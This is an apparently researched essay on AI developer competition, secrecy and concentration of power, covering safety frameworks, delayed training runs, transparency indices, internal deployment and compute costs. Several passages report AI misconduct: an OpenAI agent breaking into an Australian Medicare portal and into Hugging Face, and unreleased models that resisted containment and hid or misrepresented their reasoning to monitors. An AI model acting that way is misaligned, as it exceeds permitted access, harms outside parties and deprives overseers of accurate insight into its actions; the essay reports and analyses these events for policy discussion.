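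Competition makes delay more expensive for developers. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures by September 2026, explained why in a passage quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog (2026). A company recovers much of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before rivals catch up and profit margins shrink. Every week of delay uses up some of that period. If competition leads companies to skimp on testing, they will probably shorten the tests.

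There is some evidence of this at OpenAI. In 2025 The Decoder noted reports that the company had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. OpenAI was moving towards automated tests backed by in-depth reviews, which could make a shorter review just as thorough. The reports fit Ball's account, but they do not establish that a rival's release date set the deadline.

Some companies have also said that their precautions may depend on what rivals do. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles severe risks. OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards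 more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism despite these conditions. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework likewise warned that Google's adoption of the framework's protections might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

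Anthropic once went further than either. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, it promised to stop training a model that reached certain thresholds unless it could be sure the model would be safe. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor reported that an executive had told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research organisation, Anthropic still commits to a minimum level of protection against chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. But it now only recommends, for the whole industry, that developers give a "strong argument" that their models will not make a catastrophe significantly more likely. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

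A developer can promise to match its rivals without being reckless. Fernández Domingos and Han's paper includes a model in which some players start safe and then copy their opponent's last move. Two such players stay safe for the whole game. But if one wrongly believes that the other has cut corners, it does the same, and the other then copies it. OpenAI's promise to confirm that the risks have changed helps protect against that mistake.

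OpenAI's clause shows that the company foresaw competitive pressure, but not that it gave in. Anthropic's change is stronger evidence, because the company dropped a promise and an executive named competitors as part of the reason.

### What people inside the companies said

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research. The signatories said that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. With so many signatures, this is hard to dismiss as the view of a few unhappy staff, but the pressure they feel may not have changed any particular decision.

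OpenAI's chief scientist describes such a decision in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026). OpenAI was directing its research towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems increasingly build their own successors. Pachocki called this "the only way to remain at the frontier of AI research", but added that greatly speeding up the field was not necessarily the right thing for researchers to do collectively. Pachocki also warned that no lab could responsibly keep scaling at full speed for much longer. OpenAI's position closely resembles that of the developers in the models, each of which does something it would rather nobody did.

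Pachocki also knew of a specific danger. OpenAI relies heavily on reading the reasoning its models write before they answer, and its tests indicated that this method was becoming less dependable as models improved. Apart from rivalry, his strongest reason to continue was that people will need powerful AI to defend themselves against dangerous AI. He also promised that OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own if necessary.

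Curi and colleagues reported that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic two days after the essay appeared, writing that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, though he believed the company was trying its best.

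Coxon gave up a job to say this, so his sincerity is hard to doubt, but he accused two companies of irresponsibility and had seen only one from the inside. Hubinger's statement is more useful for judging the race claim because he stayed. He is a senior researcher who kept working on a technology he thinks might kill everyone, at a company he considers well-intentioned. Competition could explain that, but so could a belief that the work is worth the risk.

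### Releases and training runs that companies delayed

Companies have also slowed down when doing so hurt them commercially. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic could have released its Claude model just before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but waited because it did not want to start a race. He thought the delay had "real commercial consequences". If his account is right, the delay did not prevent the race, because OpenAI released ChatGPT anyway.

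OpenAI delayed Astra for extra safety tests in 2026, and after its models broke into Hugging Face, it paused parts of its frontier model development. It also changed several safety practices. These decisions show that OpenAI does not always put speed first. But by the time of the pause, it had suffered an embarrassing accident and faced close public scrutiny, so the pause is weaker evidence of how it behaves when nothing has gone wrong.

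Anthropic's delay in November 2026 is a better test, because the company says no incident prompted it. It postponed pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the trained parameters a thief would need to copy it. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reported that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical staff from improving its models to projects such as alignment. The delay did not affect the models customers already used.

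*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. For a company three months ahead, six weeks is half the lead. One commenter wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining a set of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a fake pause.

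Anthropic's decision to delay training its latest AI model would have been more convincing if the company had announced it before selling shares to the public. In September, Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's worries had not led Anthropic to postpone the sale. Anthropic sold the shares on 19 November, raising $81 billion, and announced the training delay 11 days later, when the news could no longer affect the sale price (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

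The delay also seems to give the world very little extra time. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports an AI Futures Project estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is presumably this small because Anthropic's other research continues, and the company can use what it learns when pretraining begins.

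Amodei and the AI Futures Project can both be right, because six weeks may be a real sacrifice for one company and still hardly change when dangerous AI arrives. The estimate also covers only timing, so it leaves out any benefit from better security or from the staff who moved to alignment.

Another of Anthropic's steps could matter more. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using a new model to help build more capable ones. The AI Futures Project predicts that if Anthropic kept to this rule while AI took over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Such a rule also puts a company at a greater disadvantage if rivals do not follow it, since it slows the company down with every new model.

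### The race to the top

Amodei accepts that commercial competition can produce a race to the bottom, but *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that it can also produce a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be responsible. By this he means showing that a responsible practice is possible and then letting the market push other companies to adopt it, rather than building safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

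Amodei's main example is recruitment. When a researcher turns down other offers to join Anthropic because of one of its practices, Amodei asks the recruit to tell the rejected companies why. Once a few people have done this, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. The recruitment effect is plausible because skilled AI researchers are scarce, and a company that keeps losing them has a strong reason to find out why.

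The evidence is mostly Amodei's own, and he has an interest in the conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but notes that applicants may say they care about Anthropic's safety practices just to get hired, which may give other companies a false idea of what recruits want. His more serious objection is that Anthropic has to stay near the front for its example to influence others, which pushes everyone to build superintelligence faster. Amodei concedes part of this, writing that a leading company can do more to raise others' standards but that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

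The Responsible Scaling Policy is a good test of the "race to the top" theory. Anthropic published the first in 2023, and Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the other companies followed within months. Writing a policy takes little effort, and recruits, customers and journalists can all see whether a company has one. Anthropic abandoned the promise to stop training, which could have been very expensive to keep, in 2026. So the race to the top seems to work best for precautions that are visible and easy to adopt. It does less to reward a company for testing a model for an extra month, because outsiders can hardly see the benefit, while customers can see that the product is late.

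### Competitive pressure or misjudgement

A developer may take too much risk because of its rivals, or because it has misjudged the danger. In the first case, it knows the risk is too high and would slow down if its rivals did. In the second, it thinks it is being careful enough and would make the same mistake without rivals.

A company that takes risks because of competitive pressure should behave differently from one that has misjudged the danger. Under pressure, a company will cut precautions when a rival is close behind or about to release a model, and restore them when its lead grows, even though it has learned nothing new about the danger. If it has misjudged the danger, it will change its behaviour in response to accidents and test results, whatever its rivals are doing.

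The record contains both patterns. OpenAI paused after its models had broken into another company, apparently without waiting for its rivals to pause, which looks like a company correcting a misjudgement. Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to stop training looks more like a response to pressure from competitors. Anthropic's six-week delay is harder to classify, since it followed neither an accident nor an agreement. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, suggests that American companies had become less worried about Chinese ones, which were falling behind because they found it harder to train on American models' answers. If that is right, Anthropic slowed down because the pressure had eased, but this is one reader's guess.

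The experiment does not separate the causes either. Participants responded to their opponents, which suggests they felt competitive pressure. But they behaved much the same whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, so many of them may not have worked out how much they stood to lose. A version in which some people played alone, earning the prize for reaching a fixed number of steps, would show how much more risk people take when they have a rival.

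Honest mistakes about danger can also speed up a race between developers. Suppose five companies assess the same danger in good faith and reach somewhat different estimates. The company with the lowest estimate will feel free to go fastest, and the others must keep up or fall behind. The most mistaken company may then set the pace for all five, even if it never knowingly neglects safety.

Pachocki's and Hubinger's statements make it hard to believe that OpenAI and Anthropic are unaware of the general danger. They are more likely to have misjudged the risk in particular decisions, such as how securely to isolate a model during a test. To tell whether a decision was a misjudgement or a response to competition, an investigator would need internal records showing who set the testing deadline, whether anyone objected, and whether the reason given was a rival's release.

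## Does the pursuit of AGI make developers more secretive?

AI companies' internal records could show whether a decision resulted from competitive pressure or misjudgement, but these records rarely become public. Carmakers and drug companies also guard their files, so this secrecy is not unusual. If the pursuit of AGI makes developers more secretive, we would expect them to withhold information that other companies would publish, or to withhold information for reasons that other companies do not have.

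### What developers hide, and from whom

A developer can hide its methods, its models' capabilities, its incidents or its plans. Each kind of secrecy harms different people, but some secrets protect the public.

| What the developer hides | Mainly from whom | Whom the secrecy may protect | Whom it may harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods, such as training techniques and data | Rivals | The developer, and the public if the method would help someone build a dangerous model | Researchers who want to check the work, and people whose writing is in the data |
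| Capabilities, such as skill at hacking | Rivals, criminals, sometimes governments | Possible victims of misuse | Governments and others who need time to prepare |
| Incidents, such as a model's escape from a test | Victims, regulators, the press | The developer's reputation, and other systems with the same unrepaired flaw | Victims, and other developers who could learn from the mistake |
| Plans, such as when to automate research | Rivals, governments, the public | The developer's lead and its freedom to act | People who would have objected to the plan |

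The harm of secrecy also depends on who isn't told. Security researchers who find a flaw in someone's software usually tell the owner at once, and the public only after the owner has repaired it. Waiting to tell the public protects users, who would be left exposed if the researchers kept the flaw from the owner too.

### From open papers to closed reports

AI companies used to publish some of their most valuable ideas. In 2017 Google researchers described the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size and listed the sources of its training data. Its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 omitted both, along with the hardware, compute and training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape" and the safety implications of large models as its reasons. In April 2025 the Financial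 Times reported that Google DeepMind was delaying strategically important papers on generative AI by six months.

Commercial motives fit the timing of OpenAI's move toward secrecy, because it began selling access to its models in 2020 and ChatGPT attracted both customers and imitators from late 2022. But OpenAI's founders had considered becoming less open when it was a few weeks old and had nothing to sell. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever wrote to Elon Musk that as they got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open". He thought sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment. OpenAI published the email in 2024, during a dispute with Musk. The email is good evidence that the goal of AGI can lead to secrecy even without a product to protect, but it does not show how much this early intention influenced the GPT-4 report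 seven years later.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the latest edition of an index that tracks how much AI companies disclose. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, of which 34 concern what goes into a model, such as data and compute, 30 the model itself, and 36 its distribution and use. The indicators touch on all four kinds of secrecy, since they include training methods, capability tests, security incidents and plans for future models. Seven companies reported on themselves. The researchers gathered the information on the other six, including Anthropic and DeepSeek, from public sources.

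| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

The drop from 58 to 41 may not be due only to growing secrecy, because the researchers also rewrote the indicators and added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek. Even so, all six companies whose changes Wan and colleagues list scored lower than the year before. Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Some companies stopped publishing information they had previously released. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Companies were most secretive about training data, training compute, and how people use their models and the effects of that use. They usually published tests of capabilities and risks, but often without enough detail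 for anyone to repeat them.

The companies pursuing AGI do not stand out very clearly for low scores, as they should if that goal were the main cause. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google score far below IBM, which got 95, but Midjourney, best known for its image generator, ties with xAI for last place at 14. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that neither Midjourney nor xAI shares any information about its training data, its models' risks or what it does to reduce them. A company's customers are a better guide to its score. The index's official page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, shows that companies that sell mainly to other businesses average around five times as many points as the rest for disclosing what goes into their models. Business customers can ask difficult questions before they sign a contract. IBM also has less to lose from openness,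 because its models are not among the most advanced and rivals have less reason to copy them.

### Models that stay inside the company

Outsiders know least about the models that only a developer's own staff can use. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), written for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it.

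Internal deployment weakens outside oversight because customers, journalists and independent researchers, who find many of the faults in public models, cannot try internal ones. An internal model may also have fewer safeguards than a public one and wider permissions on the company's computers. Most importantly, the company can use it for AI research. A model that secretly pursued its own aims could then influence its successors before anyone outside the company had a chance to notice.

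Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 American and European legal texts and found that some explicitly cover internal use and that most could be read to apply before a product goes on sale. Laws may still not fill the gap, because people often assume that rules on "deployment" begin at the sale, and a regulator might have to win a dispute over the wording.

Stix and colleagues expected companies to keep more of their models for internal use. AI researchers are scarce and expensive, so a model that can do their job may be worth more to a company if it is used internally than if it is sold. The leading company could use such a model to extend its lead, and might release fewer models so that rivals had less to learn from. In April 2025 this was mostly a prediction. Stix and colleagues acknowledged that there was no public evidence on whether companies applied less scrutiny to their internal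 systems.

More recent evidence suggests that safety concerns are another reason to keep models internal. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report published on 24 November, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. According to these sources, the models had proved difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests, and some showed signs of hiding their reasoning or writing a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Staff were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

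Stix and colleagues feared that companies would keep models internal to protect their lead, whereas these employees want to do so to protect the public. In either case, outsiders would be unable to observe the models. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and the break-in at Hugging Face supports this, since the models responsible were unreleased. The sources are anonymous, so it is hard to tell how many staff share these doubts.

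Neither company hides that it has such models. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, and published the proof. A company can therefore advertise what a model can do while nobody outside the company can examine how it behaves.

### What Anthropic removed from METR's assessment

In 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests frontier AI models, got an unusually close look inside Anthropic to study how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small team spent 11 weeks on the question between August and October. The team reviewed performance data on released and unreleased models, compute and staffing figures, and employee surveys, and it interviewed about 15 employees. METR did not have unrestricted access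 to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI assistance accounted for roughly 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica notes that the estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falling to 1.4 times if METR includes other companies' models.

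Readers of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) cannot check most of the reasoning behind its conclusions. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, while METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended on the missing material. METR writes that it could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the confidential material could help its competitors move faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Other experts might therefore have drawn different conclusions from it, which makes the redactions a more serious loss than if the evidence were unambiguous.

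Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the redactions cover technical recipes and also the analysis of what might slow the acceleration down, which governments would need in order to judge how much time they have. He also argues that someone who saw only the public models could think progress was continuing at much the same rate, apart from one jump. The acceleration becomes clear only when the unreleased models are included.

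Anthropic had already published a more reassuring account in the public version of its August risk report, where it wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. In that version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the company might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold.

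The public statement was not false, since it was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but it left out the doubt that mattered most to readers. Including that doubt would not have shown rivals how to train a model. It might still have made them hurry, since the formal models suggest that learning of a competitor's strength can make a race more dangerous. That risk is a much stronger reason to withhold the information from competitors than from a government. Mowshowitz endorses a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report, which would let legislators see the evidence without making it public.

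### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI model researching the cost of Australian healthcare got into a government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It found a way to make the server run its instructions through the public reporting interface, without a private account or password. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that, according to the government, the agent accessed both public and non-public files. OpenAI said the model had reached aggregate statistics and internal file names. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said it had also written files to an internal server, which investigators had not yet confirmed when *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (Novaknown, 2026) reported both accounts. Both sides said there was no evidence that the model had reached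 patient records.

The delay caused at least as much anger as the breach. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) assembles a timeline from press reports and OpenAI's statement:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18 June | The model gets into the portal |
| Mid-August | OpenAI discovers this while reviewing earlier activity after the Hugging Face break-in |
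| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible |
| 11 September | The agency reads the email |
| 15 September | The agency tells the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cybersecurity |
| 22 September | The agency first contacts OpenAI for details |

Secrecy explains only part of the 84 days between the breach and the email. For roughly the first eight weeks, OpenAI did not know what its model had done, which is a monitoring failure. It then knew for nearly four weeks without telling the Australian government. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating to give a detailed account, but accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met Sam Altman earlier in September and said Altman did not mention the breach. Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026,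 *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). The government was not quick either, since its agency took another 12 days to contact OpenAI.

OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September, between the discovery and the email, so it had a commercial reason to avoid bad news at the time. Nothing published shows that the launch caused the four-week delay, and embarrassment and slow legal review are enough to explain it. Companies with no interest in AGI have behaved worse. In 2016 hackers stole data on 57 million of Uber's customers and drivers, and Uber concealed the theft for about a year.

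### Whether openness would be safer

Nick Bostrom argued in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that the effects of openness depend on what a developer shares. He expected openness to do mostly good in the short term, because more people could use and improve the technology. Sharing code and science near the arrival of advanced AI could be dangerous, because it would keep competitors close together and leave the leader no time for precautions. Sharing capabilities might have the same effect. But he thought openness about safety measures and goals was probably good in both the short and the long term, since rivals could copy the safety measures and the public could object to bad goals.

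Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, once accepted the argument that openness would intensify the race, but *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (Kokotajlo, 2025) explains why he changed his mind. He now thinks rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway, so secrecy no longer does much to slow them. He also thinks secrecy fails against the rivals who matter most. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, kept its work from Congress but not from Soviet spies, and he expects China to find out about an American AGI project even if the American public does not.

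Secrecy leaves the hardest decisions to very few people. Kokotajlo guesses that companies usually announce a new capability three to nine months after first achieving it. If AGI arrived during that gap, a few dozen employees might have to work out whether it could be trusted, while company leaders and some officials decided which of the employees' warnings to believe. Even if the system proved trustworthy, those leaders would have it to themselves. Kokotajlo used to think the solution was for good people to build AGI first, but he came to believe that they would be tempted too.

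He proposes that companies publish the test scores of their best internal models, explain publicly why they think the models are safe, and let employees criticise that explanation without asking permission. At least ten thousand outside researchers would get monitored access to the models, but the companies would keep the weights secret. One reader objected that publicity would not spread power, because the US government would take control of the project once it understood what was at stake. This is a serious objection to openness as a remedy for concentrated power. It weakens the safety argument less, since outside researchers could still find faults that a small team had missed.

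Almost everyone in this debate accepts some secrecy about model weights. Anyone who stole the weights of a dangerous model could strip out its safeguards and run it indefinitely, and the developer could not take it back. Sharing confidential information also creates more places to steal it from. METR discloses in its list of updates that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its systems, though it believes they got nothing sensitive.

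The security case is equally strong for some capabilities. In April 2026 Anthropic judged its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, too good at hacking for general release, and gave it to selected organisations so that they could repair their software first. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research group Epoch AI found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of trend, but was unsure how much better it was at finding them in practice. By November OpenAI was also restricting a cybersecurity model to vetted users, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026).

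Restricting access to a model is different from hiding it. Anthropic publicly described what Mythos could do but limited who could use it, which gave defenders a warning as well as a head start. But Anthropic chose which defenders got access, and Epoch AI had to rely on public evidence to judge whether the restriction was justified. The restriction was also temporary, as Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, in June, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

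### Reports, laws and open weights

Some developers have become more open about risk while becoming more secretive about their methods. In October 2025, METR reviewed redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models (*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). It has since published several more reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. Outside researchers spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic and another three weeks doing the same at OpenAI. They found new vulnerabilities at both companies, and these vulnerabilities then became public. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*.

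This is far more than companies published about their internal systems a few years ago, but they still choose what to show. A report can also look more open than it is. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic did not ask for comment on any specific redactions in its February 2026 report. Yet the report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, such as internal tests and a staff survey, and only summarized the results. Evaluators' access also depends on the company's continued goodwill, which is why some people want them embedded in companies permanently.

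Laws now require some disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. They must also send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, which partly closes the gap that Stix and colleagues described. But the Act counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. A break-in at a statistics portal would probably not qualify, and any report would go to California rather than Australia.

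Open-weight developers are the strongest evidence against the view that pursuing AGI must lead to secrecy. DeepSeek, whose founder named AGI as its aim, lets anyone download its models. It has also published detailed accounts of its training methods, including one in *Nature* in 2025. Anyone can test an open-weight model, so its capabilities are almost impossible to hide. Open weights may also limit the market power of companies that keep their models closed.

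Developers that release their models' weights can still keep other information secret. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with its full data recipe. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30 out of 100 in the transparency index, below the average for all companies. Openness may also be a strategy for companies that are behind, since they have fewer secrets to lose and more to gain from developers who build on their work. On 1 September 2026 the top four models in the ranking Mozilla used were closed and the next four were open. Mark Zuckerberg, long an advocate of open models, wrote in July 2025 that superintelligence would require Meta to be "careful about what we choose to open source". If DeepSeek took the lead and kept releasing its best weights, that would be much stronger evidence that a developer can pursue AGI openly.

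### Which secrets the AGI goal explains

Trade secrecy explains most of what developers hide about their methods. They have expensive techniques that rivals would copy, and training data that authors might sue over. A company that makes image generators can be as secretive as one pursuing AGI, and DeepSeek shares techniques while pursuing AGI. Sutskever's email is the main reason to think that pursuing AGI adds to this secrecy, at least at OpenAI.

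Security explains guarding weights and restricting Mythos better than the pursuit of AGI does. A company that thought AGI was impossible would still have good reason to keep a model with expert hacking skills away from criminals. The Medicare delay can be explained without AGI or security, since companies of every kind are slow to report embarrassing incidents.

The AGI goal explains more about what companies say about AI's role in building better AI. A company that only sold software would have good reason to advertise that its product had doubled its own engineers' speed. Anthropic chose the more modest public wording. It also removed most of the evidence METR valued, because that evidence could speed up other developers. Trade secrecy could explain the removal, since the evidence presumably includes valuable know-how, but it explains the wording less well. The best explanation is probably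 that the speed of AI research shows how close a company is to something that would alarm governments and rivals. However, Anthropic may just have been cautious about an uncertain number, and this is one company's report.

Developers announce that they are pursuing AGI because the goal attracts investors and staff, and OpenAI's president welcomed reporters to the "AGI era". Kokotajlo's prediction that a company would keep the arrival of AGI secret therefore looks doubtful, at least for a model it wants to sell. Companies say less about the decisions they make along the way. For example, the public learned from anonymous employees that Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to stop releasing their best models.

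Companies ordinarily sell their best product, and an AI developer that kept its best model for internal use would give up revenue. So far, the people arguing for this at Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly cited safety. If a developer learned to control such a model and still kept it internal to build the next one, the pursuit of AGI would be by far the most likely reason.

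## Does the pursuit of AGI concentrate power?

The claim that companies pursuing AGI concentrate power can refer to the AI market, to politics, or to an extreme case in which a handful of people control the future. For now, these companies get most of their power by selling products, raising money and influencing governments. But a company that kept its best model private and used it to build the next one could get increasingly far ahead of everyone else.

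| Kind of power | How it could become concentrated | Does AGI have to exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Market power | Only a few firms can pay for compute and researchers | No |
| Political power | Governments depend on those firms, or fear their collapse | No, although promising AGI can add to a firm's influence |
| Control of the future | AI replaces the people whose cooperation rulers now need | Yes, or something close to it |

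### The cost of competing

Few companies can afford to build the most capable models. *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (Morales, 2026) puts large technology companies' spending at over $1 trillion, with another $745 billion expected in 2026. Model developers' computing bills are growing even faster. Josh You's analysis for Epoch AI, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's bill for the third quarter of 2026 at almost $10 billion, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has been growing about threefold a year.

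Training the finished model accounts for surprisingly little of Anthropic's spending on compute. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. On Nvidia H100 chips working at 40% of their top speed and costing $2 an hour each, 10^26 operations would cost around $140 million, less than 1% of what Anthropic now spends on compute in a year. Most of the rest presumably goes on experiments and running models for customers. A newcomer might therefore raise enough money to train one large model but not enough to do the research that would make it good.

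Large companies can also spread the cost of research over more users. If a model costs $1 billion to develop, that is $1 each for a billion users and $100 each for ten million. But every answer uses compute, so an extra user costs an AI company more than it costs the maker of a word processor. Size has not yet made OpenAI profitable. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) that OpenAI's adjusted operating loss for the third quarter was $10.9 billion, slightly more than its revenue.

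Researchers are expensive too. In June 2025 Altman said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Researchers also need a lot of AI to do their jobs. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports that OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a working year. OpenAI pays only what it costs to run the models, whereas a start-up using them would have to pay the list price.

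Developers that could not meet these costs alone turned to the big cloud companies, which rent out computing power. As the AI Now Institute points out, Microsoft backed OpenAI, while Amazon and Google backed Anthropic. Some of this money returns to the cloud companies as revenue. If a cloud company invests $10 billion in a developer, for example, the developer may spend it on that company's servers. Both companies then look more successful, although no outside customer has paid for anything.

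The cloud companies are now borrowing heavily as well. Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026) that the largest were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and warned that trouble in one part of it was more likely to spread. A crash could leave the market more concentrated, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft have other profitable businesses and could buy the data centres and hire the staff of developers that failed.

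Anthropic's share offering in November 2026 gave it a source of money independent of the cloud companies. According to the Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), the first day's closing price valued the company at about $1.75 trillion. Anthropic therefore raised $81 billion by selling only about 5% of itself. That would pay for two years of compute at its third-quarter rate, or about one year if its spending kept quadrupling. The sale spread ownership more widely, but few other companies could have raised that much by selling such a small stake.

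Compute is also concentrated geographically. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimate that 72% of the world's new AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Several competing companies own the American share.

### What keeps the market open

Despite these costs, no developer has established a lasting lead. In *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI risk, says that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another for a couple of years, and that ChatGPT and Claude are fairly interchangeable. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 took the record on Epoch AI's index of capabilities from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and within about a week GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. Customers can switch easily between such similar products, which limits what each company can charge. OpenAI's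 growth is not guaranteed either, since Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) reports that its annualised revenue stayed at about $50 billion between September and November.

New companies have entered the market, though usually with help from a rich backer. Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) complain in *Artificial Power*, the AI Now Institute's main report on the subject, that challengers such as Stability AI and Inflection AI had faded, leaving much the same firms in charge. But Anthropic was one of those challengers, and it is now among the most valuable companies in the world, although it needed money from two existing giants to get there. Elon Musk, the world's richest man, put money into his own company, xAI.

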